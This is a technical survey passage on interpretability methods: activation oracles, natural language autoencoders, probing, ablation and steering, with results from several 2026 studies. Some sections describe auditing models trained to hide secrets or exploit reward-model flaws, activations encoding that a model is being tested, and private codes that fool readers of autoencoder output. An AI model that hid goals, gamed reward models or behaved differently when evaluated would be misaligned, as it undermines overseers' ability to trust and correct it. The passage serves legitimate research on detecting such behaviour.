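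Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models play the word game Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never states it. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Another model follows an instruction that appears in its prompt only in encoded form. On that task, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method scored 52 percent. On all four such auditing tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as the earlier methods that used internals, and on three they also did at least as well as the best method that only prompts the model.

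### Natural language autoencoders

Activation Oracles mostly learn from questions whose answers researchers can work out from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for such answers by adding a model that works in the opposite direction. (Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.) The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a description d of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R sees only d and tries to produce h again. Both start as copies of the studied model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Training minimises the average squared error

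L = E‖h − R(d)‖², where V generates d from h.

To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

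This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give snippets of text to the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and ask it to summarise the features that a model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser first learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from this style. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

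Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three Claude models, mostly on ordinary text. They checked the descriptions on five tasks where they could predict what the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

The descriptions also helped researchers form hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. This would have been hard to find with an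 oracle, because someone would first have had to think of asking about Russian.

### Does the description only restate the input?

Suppose a verbaliser receives an activation from a text about the United States and correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. The studied model may have retrieved this fact, and the verbaliser may have read it from the activation. But the verbaliser may instead have read only "United States" and supplied the dollar itself, as anyone with the text could have done.

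Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, try to distinguish these possibilities. They define privileged information as information that can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting the model. A reader that sees only the input text should do badly on a test of verbalisers that requires privileged information.

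They chose six sets of questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. The questions ask for a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product and the constellation of a star. The studied model and the verbaliser were copies of the same model, either Llama 3 or Ministral, each with eight billion parameters. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave that same model the original text and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies:

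| What answers the question | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser with LatentQA-style tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The two models have equal averages for Llama 3 but differ on some tasks. The tuned verbaliser did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), and the text-only model did better on foods (0.58 against 0.45). An answer counts only if it appears within the first 20 tokens, which may favour the tuned verbaliser, since it has learned to answer briefly.

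The result shows that these questions can't test whether a verbaliser conveys privileged information. The verbaliser may still use such information, since two systems may reach the same answer in different ways.

#### Answering from reconstructed text

The verbaliser could answer from the text only if it could recover the text from the activations. The proof that an activation almost always identifies its input does not show whether a trained model can do this in practice. Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate copy of Llama 3 to reconstruct texts from their activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a dataset of web documents. They then applied this copy to the test questions and gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on activations.

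| Task | Tuned verbaliser | Answers from reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The average is again 0.64 in both columns. The reconstruction used the activations at every position, as the tuned verbaliser does. Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate. With the better of the two reconstruction models, answers based on it were right 5 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the task. Patchscopes was right 21 to 73 percent of the time, but it inserted the activation into every layer in turn, and one right answer among the outputs was enough. With one attempt from the same layer, it was right only 6 to 16 percent of the time.

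Recovering the text and then answering the question is therefore enough to explain most of the tuned verbaliser's performance. The verbaliser need not do this in two separate steps, or ever produce the whole text.

### When the two models have learned different facts

A better test needs facts that the studied model has learned and the verbaliser hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people and gave each one a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned the studied model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They didn't give the verbaliser those texts, and the prompts that produced the activations didn't contain the answers.

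There were three versions of the data. In the original version, the attributes fit common associations with the person's name. In the shuffled version, Li and colleagues reassigned the attributes at random. In the fantasy version, they invented both the names and the attributes. The results for country of origin, with Llama 3, show the pattern:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Tuned verbaliser |
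|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbaliser apparently reached an accuracy of 0.72 by recognising the name and guessing a country that suited it, rather than reading what the model had learned. When the activations came from the model trained on shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones.

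Patchscopes did somewhat better on shuffled sports and games, scoring 0.24 and 0.27. Li and colleagues attribute this to its many attempts at guessing from relatively few common sports and board games.

Next they trained the verbaliser on the fantasy facts too, and it reached accuracies between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the attribute. It might have needed to learn the vocabulary before it could read the facts, so Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, pairing a verbaliser that had learned the facts with a studied model that never had. A verbaliser that only reported what the activation encoded should have failed, but the accuracies were between 0.12 and 0.45.

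Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this experiment, so some of this may be guessing. Comparing the two situations is more informative. The tuned verbaliser averages 0.24 over the six attributes when the studied model has learned the facts and 0.27 when it hasn't. For Patchscopes, the averages are 0.35 and 0.37. If the questions were equally difficult in both experiments, the studied model's knowledge made no visible difference.

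The verbaliser may not be the only cause of these poor results, because a linear probe trained on the studied model's activations averaged only 0.25. Perhaps the model retrieves a person's favourite food only when it needs it, in which case the activations may contain little for any method to find. The tests also used models with eight billion parameters, and Li and colleagues note that larger ones might behave differently.

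### Evidence that oracles read more than the text

To address this challenge, Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled data, with 100 invented people and 500 biographies or interviews for each. The fine-tuned model processed a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle answered questions about the person from the activations. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the model before it was fine-tuned.

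For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent with an untrained verbaliser to about 14 percent with the full training data. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 percent, and the amount of training data made no clear difference. The attributes weren't in the prompt or among the facts the oracle had learned, and they didn't follow from the name. The improvement on the open models is therefore good evidence that the oracle read information the studied model had added to the input.

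It is still a small share of what the model had learned. Asked open-ended questions directly, the fine-tuned models were right more than 80 percent of the time. (On yes-or-no questions about the same facts they were close to chance, so the knowledge was fairly fragile.)

This also means that the facts weren't privileged in Li and colleagues' strict sense, because one could get them by prompting the model. The same goes for some of the secrets in the auditing tasks, since a prompt that already contained the words "The secret is" often made a secretive model complete the sentence. These experiments show that an oracle can read facts absent from the input, but not that it can read facts no prompt would reveal, the ability that would matter most for a model that deliberately withholds something.

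#### Two cases from natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents about an Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model as an auditor to find out why the first one behaved strangely. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the auditor could identify the cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't reliably help.

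The texts used to train the natural language autoencoder didn't mention the Oxford study, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the study before it read any activations. Given Li and colleagues' results, we can't tell how much of a description that mentions the study comes from the activation and how much from the verbaliser. This matters less to an auditor, because both reflect what the model under investigation learned.

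The other case is whether a model's activations encode that it is being tested. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's response, and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, two counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic.

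In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that an activation encoding the prompt's artificial style would give the same results. This is a strong objection, because the style is part of the input. Some descriptions named the format of a particular benchmark, which a careful reader of the prompt could also have recognised. The model may still register that the prompt is a test, as the descriptions say, but the experiments don't show whether the descriptions reflect this or only what the prompt looks like.

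### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

A natural language autoencoder has a built-in check that an oracle lacks, because the reconstructor must recover the activation from the description. But the reward depends on the description d only through the vector R(d), so a true description and a false one that produce the same vector get the same reward. A high FVE therefore doesn't show that the description is accurate.

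Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a two-part description. The first part states that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second states that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to recover the activation, we could delete the second, or replace it with the false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would change only as much as the new words happened to shift it. A description can therefore score well on this check by identifying the activation, without correctly explaining what the activation does.

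Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that the objective doesn't guarantee truth, and measured how often claims about the input were false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports their figures for Opus 4.6, where the text supported 64 percent of claims about its theme, 28 percent about particular people or things, and 24 percent about details. The false claims usually fit the topic. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the description named a real historical source that the text didn't mention.

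On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Reconstruction quality therefore gives some evidence of whether claims are true, but the effect was too noisy for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes, and for claims that recur at several neighbouring positions, since these are more often true.

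#### Starting from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests how well an autoencoder can reconstruct activations when its descriptions are false. The experimenters trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For a second, they had Claude write false descriptions for the warm start, then continued with the same reinforcement learning.

| | Usual start | False start |
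|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99 percent of the claims it generated were false or nonsensical. Reconstruction training also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate than it was after the warm start.

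Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, which probably explains part of the result. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that token still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the true topic in ways the reconstructor could learn.

Reinforcement learning does remove useless words. In another run, every description in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared after fewer than 100 of about 780 training steps. Because length was limited, the verbaliser got a better reward by using the space for something that depended on the activation. Training therefore selects for words that help the reconstruction, whether or not they are true.

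#### Telling activations apart and telling claims apart

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The experiment uses a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scores descriptions with its reconstructor, R. For a description c and an activation h, the score is cos(R(c), h), so a description scores higher when its reconstruction is closer in direction to h.

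When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the right description won all 320 comparisons. In a harder test with 40 candidate activations, the reconstruction identified the right one 95 percent of the time.

Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in the correct description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions 60.2 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. With only 35 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from 47 to 73 percent, and includes chance.

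The angles between the reconstructed and true activations explain why. With the original description, the angle is already about 22 degrees. A false claim increases it by an average of 0.06 degrees, a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different conversation by almost 24 degrees. The reconstructor is therefore more sensitive to light rewording than to a false claim that leaves the wording nearly unchanged.

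The experiment assumes that the original description is true, which is an important weakness. If most specific claims are false, as in the other experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, many comparisons may have been between two false statements. We would then expect even a perfect judge of truth to get a result near 50 percent. The angles don't depend on this assumption, and they alone show that changing a single claim hardly changes the score.

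Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion with more data. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a published Qwen autoencoder, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2 percent of them. The true share may well be higher, because the test also missed much of the information that Dingeto knew was present. Masking the content words made the reconstruction fail, but paraphrasing did little harm, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

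### Private codes

The reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. Suppose a verbaliser writes "the mirror is red" whenever a story takes place at a market, and the reconstructor learns to map "red" to a market. The reconstruction will be good, but a human reader will be misled about the mirror. Since the two models train together, nothing prevents such a convention from developing.

Dingeto looked for these private codes in small models trained on stories and market scenes that followed a fixed template, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. On the affected parts of the template, the percentage of claims that the reconstruction relied on was 30 to 80 points higher than the percentage of claims that were true.

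To check whether these were private conventions, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's descriptions. It relied on the coded words in only 8 to 23 percent of cases, compared with 53 to 89 percent for the original. It still relied on true claims, so it wasn't simply worse.

The published autoencoders for real language models show much less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and reordered their paragraphs, and the FVE fell only a little. In Denamganaï's experiment, a paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction by 2.1 percent of the distance to another conversation's description, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 percent. About one paraphrase in twenty did much more damage, for no reason a person could see in the text. The warm start in English probably helps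 to prevent codes, but the experiments don't show that it would keep doing so with much longer training.

#### Attempts to reduce false claims

To fix this, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both raised the reward, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbaliser had mainly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

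Dingeto had more success by training the studied model to keep chosen facts easy for small linear classifiers to read from its activations. In the template models, new verbalisers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the rate was only about 45 percent, but it was almost zero without the extra training. A probe could also distinguish the verbaliser's true claims about these facts from its false ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.82 for the ordinary model.

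This is useful for someone who is still training a model and can list the facts that matter. It doesn't help interpret an existing model, because the model with the readable activations is a different one.

Denamganaï suggests giving the verbaliser a second objective that rewards descriptions for distinguishing true accounts from false ones. This could work for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. For claims about what a model plans or intends, someone would first need to know the right answers.

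### What oracles and autoencoders miss

Oracles rarely indicate when they are guessing. Karvonen and colleagues note that they did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles tend to answer even when they have little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes to a question's wording could shift the scores of oracles they trained by about 10 percentage points. One of these oracles, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Such errors are hard to notice because the question suggests what a sensible answer would be.

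Descriptions generated without a question avoid that cue, but they can leave out what the researcher wants to know. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Simply reading the response detected this more often than the autoencoder did. The descriptions often didn't mention a test even at positions right next to the relevant words. So when a description omits a topic, that is weak evidence that the activation doesn't encode it.

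The descriptions also depend on the layer. In the model trained to exploit reward models, an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while descriptions from one for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only the particular habits the model had learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it possible that some information can't be put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden behaviour that the model can't describe.

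A verbaliser may also be unnecessary for many practical questions. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could detect a model's false statements from a single activation, but that prompting a model worked well too.

### The same question for preimages

An ε-preimage protects against the error that Li and colleagues found in verbalisers, even though it consists of inputs and so might seem even more limited to restating the input. A text belongs to the set only if its activation in the studied model is close to the one being interpreted. If the inversion decoder has learned that people called Maria often come from a certain country, it may propose more texts about that country, but any whose activations are not close are excluded.

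If the studied model adds knowledge to the input, the set can show it only through which inputs are close together. For example, in the GPT-2 XL head, the neighbours for a Czech subject mentioned Prague, Bohemia or the word "Czech". Nothing in the word "Prague" indicates a connection with Bohemia, so the model must have learned the association in training.

We could apply this to the invented people. Suppose the studied model has learned that Maria Silva and some other people in the data like pizza. If its activation for "My name is Maria Silva" encodes her favourite food, the ε-preimage should contain the names of other pizza lovers more often than expected by chance. As a control, we could compute the same set in the original model, before fine-tuning. Any grouping by favourite food that appears only after fine-tuning must come from what the model learned.

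The researcher would still have to recognise what the names have in common, because the word "pizza" needn't appear in any of the inputs. Finding a shared attribute is also harder if the activation encodes several attributes at once. With 100 people and ten equally common values per attribute, about ten people share any given food, but only about one has any given combination of food and drink. The ε-preimage might then contain only Maria Silva, even though the activation encodes everything the model has learned about her. Measuring distances within a suitable subspace could separate the attributes.

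Some knowledge can't appear in a preimage. A model trained to hint at the word "moon" may encode that word in its activations for every prompt. The word then doesn't affect which inputs have activations close together, so no choice of ε will reveal it. An oracle learns to read activations from a model without this training, so it can detect the word even though it is encoded in all of the new model's activations.

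## From encoded to used to represented: what observation leaves undecided

Suppose an activation encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the model writes "is" after "The dog" and "are" after "The dogs". It is tempting to argue like this:

1. The activation encodes a feature.
2. The model's behaviour depends on that feature.
3. So the model uses this encoding to produce the behaviour.

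An activation can encode the subject's grammatical number, and the model's choice of verb can depend on that number, without the model using that encoding to choose the verb. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, both 1 for a plural subject and both 0 for a singular one, and the later layers use only the second. The first coordinate encodes the number perfectly, but we could set it to any value without changing the verb.

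Observation cannot reveal which copy the model reads, because the two coordinates are equal on every input. They have the same ε-preimages at every tolerance, and a probe is equally accurate on both.

Unread copies are probably common in transformers, because information can remain in the residual stream after the last component that uses it. The first premise also excludes very little. An activation almost always identifies its input, so it determines every feature of the text up to that point. If "encodes" means only this, the argument implies that every such activation contributes to everything the model does with the text. Adding a tolerance or limiting the reader makes the premise stricter, but the unread copy still satisfies it.

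The model's mistakes strengthen the argument somewhat. If the model chooses the wrong verb exactly when the activation encodes the wrong number, a connection seems likely. But an error in an earlier layer could make both copies wrong, and the copy the model doesn't read would then predict the mistakes just as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) describes the general problem that something earlier in the network may affect both the activation and the output.

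### Removing a feature

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in its last layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a feature from the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with a new classifier on what was left until the classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

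Removing directions can do damage whatever those directions encode, so a control removed the same number of random ones. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly. (This is so high because the word itself was visible in the input.)

| Feature | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
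| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could identify phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information made word prediction very slightly better. Removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction much more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and removing 738 random ones did almost as much harm as removing the information about grammatical relations.

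Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing a feature (p = 0.87). A test on six data points can detect only a very strong correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence.

These results are evidence about the last step only. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The results also depend on the task. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent.

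Removing a feature can also remove other information. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the removed feature and retrained the prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a later layer might still extract the feature in another way.

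### Models that reason in vectors

The gap between encoding and use matters more when researchers treat decoded content as a record of a model's reasoning. Aswal and colleagues examined two such cases, Coconut and CODI. These training methods make a model compute several vectors, called latent thoughts, between the question and the answer, each feeding into the next. The experiments used versions of GPT-2 Small with six latent thoughts.

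In one task, the model had to follow a chain of statements through a graph of concepts. Coconut's decoded thoughts look like a search through the graph, with more and more probability on the concepts that lead to the right answer.

The control without feedback, which shows the same pattern, goes through the same training stages as Coconut but has learned placeholder tokens instead of thoughts. Aswal and colleagues also trained a control that keeps the feedback but mixes up the stages. There the pattern reversed, and probability fell as the search went deeper. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training, not the feedback.

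They then removed the thoughts (or placeholders) when testing the models. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Control with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

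On the graph task, Coconut does equally well without the vectors that appear to contain its search. On arithmetic, it depends on them heavily.

A model can also depend on vectors in which the logit lens finds no clear pattern. In GPT-2, CODI's thought vectors decode alternately to intermediate results and to formatting. Aswal and colleagues found no such alternation in the larger Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but removing the thoughts still lowered its arithmetic score from 44.6 to 23.5 percent.

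Unchanged accuracy after the thoughts are removed doesn't prove that the model doesn't use them when they are present, since it may compute the answer another way without them. Aswal and colleagues therefore also patched thoughts from one question into a run on a question with a different answer. On the graph task, this did nothing to restore the first question's answer. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together restored that answer better than patching the prompt did, for both Coconut and CODI.

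Finally, they looked for the directions within each thought to which the model's loss is most sensitive. For Coconut on the graph task, about 12 of 768 dimensions captured most of this sensitivity. Removing these components changed almost nothing, but strongly amplifying them flipped the answer more often than amplifying random directions did.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, rather than information being simply used or unused. The conclusion is reasonable, but the amplification experiment supports it only weakly. Multiplying the components by up to 100 shows that the model can respond to these directions, but not that it does so when the components are their normal size.

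### What recorded activations leave open

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general result. Researchers often select sparse autoencoder directions whose activity correlates with some behaviour, then steer or ablate them to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen ask whether the recorded data determine what steering or ablating a direction will do.

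Let H be the recorded activation and F(H) the output that the rest of the model computes from it, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. Choose any observed activation x₁ and any vector ζ at right angles to V, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁).

For every observed activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the second term is zero. F and F_ζ therefore agree on all the data, and no correlation, probe or other statistic can show which of them the model computes.

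But if we add a vector u to the activation, the effect under F_ζ differs from the effect under F by ζᵀu. If u has any component outside V, we can choose ζ to make this difference any real number, so the data determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

For example, suppose the observed activations (a, b) are (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. The output could be a, a + 5b or a − 5b. Adding 1 to b would change the output by 0, 5 or −5, respectively.

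The unread copy is a case of this. Its two coordinates are always equal, so the activations vary only along the diagonal, and changing one coordinate alone moves them off it. Guo and colleagues use such a pair as an example. A regression on the first coordinate predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the real effect is zero.

#### The assumptions

The result assumes that the output is a fixed, smooth function of the activation, and that the intervention adds something to the activation without changing the later computation. It also assumes that if a function F is a possible description of the model, so is F plus any linear function. This last assumption matters most, because it fails for someone who has the model's weights and can calculate which function the model computes. The result therefore limits only what we can learn from recorded activations and outputs.

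How much of a steering vector lies outside V depends on the data. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so each group's activations spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside that span. Activations from a large corpus would span many more dimensions, so directions in which they never vary may be rare. But estimates of a direction's effect will still be unreliable if activations vary only slightly along it.

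#### Gradients

Gradients supply part of what is missing. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output would change with a very small change in each coordinate. A backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, computes it from an ordinary run without changing any activation. For an edit Δ(H), the predicted average effect is

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)].

The output's rate of change with respect to each coordinate separates the two copies of the subject's number, because it is zero for the coordinate that no later layer reads. Like other observational methods, computing this rate leaves the run unaltered, but it also uses the weights of the later layers, which a probe on recorded activations doesn't.

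Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. For small steering steps, the actual effect almost exactly matched the gradient's prediction, with a median ratio between 1.000 and 1.001. Regression coefficients typically overestimated the effect by more than a hundredfold.

When they ablated single autoencoder directions, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the regression did so in 17 to 35 percent. The regression did worse than a coin toss partly because it used only the last position, so it predicted zero for any direction active only at earlier positions, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

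In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the direction that the observational ranking put first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, despite changing the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their main results, so it only illustrates the problem.

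A gradient predicts the effects of very small changes, and larger changes can have quite different effects. When an attention head gives one token 99.99 percent of its attention, slightly weakening the cause of that attention has almost no effect on the head, but removing the cause could redirect the head completely. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a direction's highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the prediction's size.

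### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Following Judea Pearl, Joshi and colleagues add a third level to associational and interventional evidence. It concerns a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made a model refuse a harmful request that it answered. The lower levels support only weaker claims. If certain activations correlate with refusals, we can say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the model represents or computes it there. If changing the activations leads to more refusals, we can claim that effect only for the tested prompts.

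Joshi and colleagues also rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure is rough because the rating depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. They list "encodes" among the words that can suggest the third level, so a paper that uses it only for what someone could tell from an activation might count as overclaiming.

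Even an association may tell us little about what a model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies that have random weights. If k of the copies do at least as well as the trained model, then

p = (1 + k) / 101.

Probes on every trained layer beat chance at judging whether film reviews are positive, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. When probes on a trained layer don't significantly beat those on the random copies, it is premature to ask whether the model uses the encoding, because the probe's success may have nothing to do with training.

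### Faults of interventions

Interventions can have this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods also produced explanations of networks with random weights. It attributes many difficulties with these methods to overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Ablating one pathway may leave the behaviour unchanged because another takes over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. So an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the component was unused.

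#### Patching part of an activation

Patching a subspace can give a false positive, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda pointed out in 2023. Suppose an activation has the coordinates (x, 0, x), where x is the feature, and the model's output is

2 × second coordinate + third coordinate.

The model ignores the first coordinate, the second is always zero, and the third carries the feature to the output, which equals x.

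We can now patch a run with x = 1 by replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run with x = 5. This component is the average of the first two coordinates, which is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second. The patch therefore raises both coordinates by 2, changing the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run.

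The patch took information from a coordinate that the model never reads and made it act through one that normally never varies, so we would wrongly conclude that the model carries the feature along this direction. Patching the whole activation avoids this error.

The risk of this kind of illusion is greatest when researchers search for a direction that produces the desired effect. It is lower for the subspaces Huang and Hahn found in GPT-2, because they used recorded activations and did not optimise for patching effects. They did, however, use patching effects to compare settings.

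#### Activations that no text produces

Steering can also put the model into a state that no input would. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove this by adapting the argument that different texts almost never share an activation. There are finitely many possible texts, so the activations they produce at a site are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a random vector to one of these activations almost surely gives a point that no text produces exactly.

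The same holds for the usual kind of steering vector, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another, if each set has at least two prompts. Someone could choose a vector that changes the activation at one position to exactly match another text's, but the activations at the next position would almost surely differ again.

Mishra and colleagues checked this with SIPIT, which recovers a text from its activations token by token. They used three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. SIPIT recovered the prompts from normal activations but always failed at the first token with steered ones. It also failed with a model whose weights they had stored in 4 bits, a case the proof doesn't cover.

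An empty exact preimage is weak evidence that an activation is abnormal, because adding a random vector of length 10⁻⁹ would also make it empty, and nobody would expect that to matter. A better test is whether the ε-preimage is empty at a reasonable tolerance, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. The distances they measured were well above zero, but we would need to compare them with normal differences between texts.

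When they took the closest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back. So if we widened ε until the set contained a prompt, it would probably be the original one without steering, on which the model behaves differently. Reading the steered activation from this set would miss what the steering had changed. The assumption that later layers respond alike to everything within ε fails here.

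SIPIT only considers prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 worked examples before the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model began to behave as it did under steering, but its activations moved farther from the steered ones. Similar behaviour can evidently come from different internal states. These searches cover a tiny part of all possible prompts, and the proof remains the main support for the exact claim.

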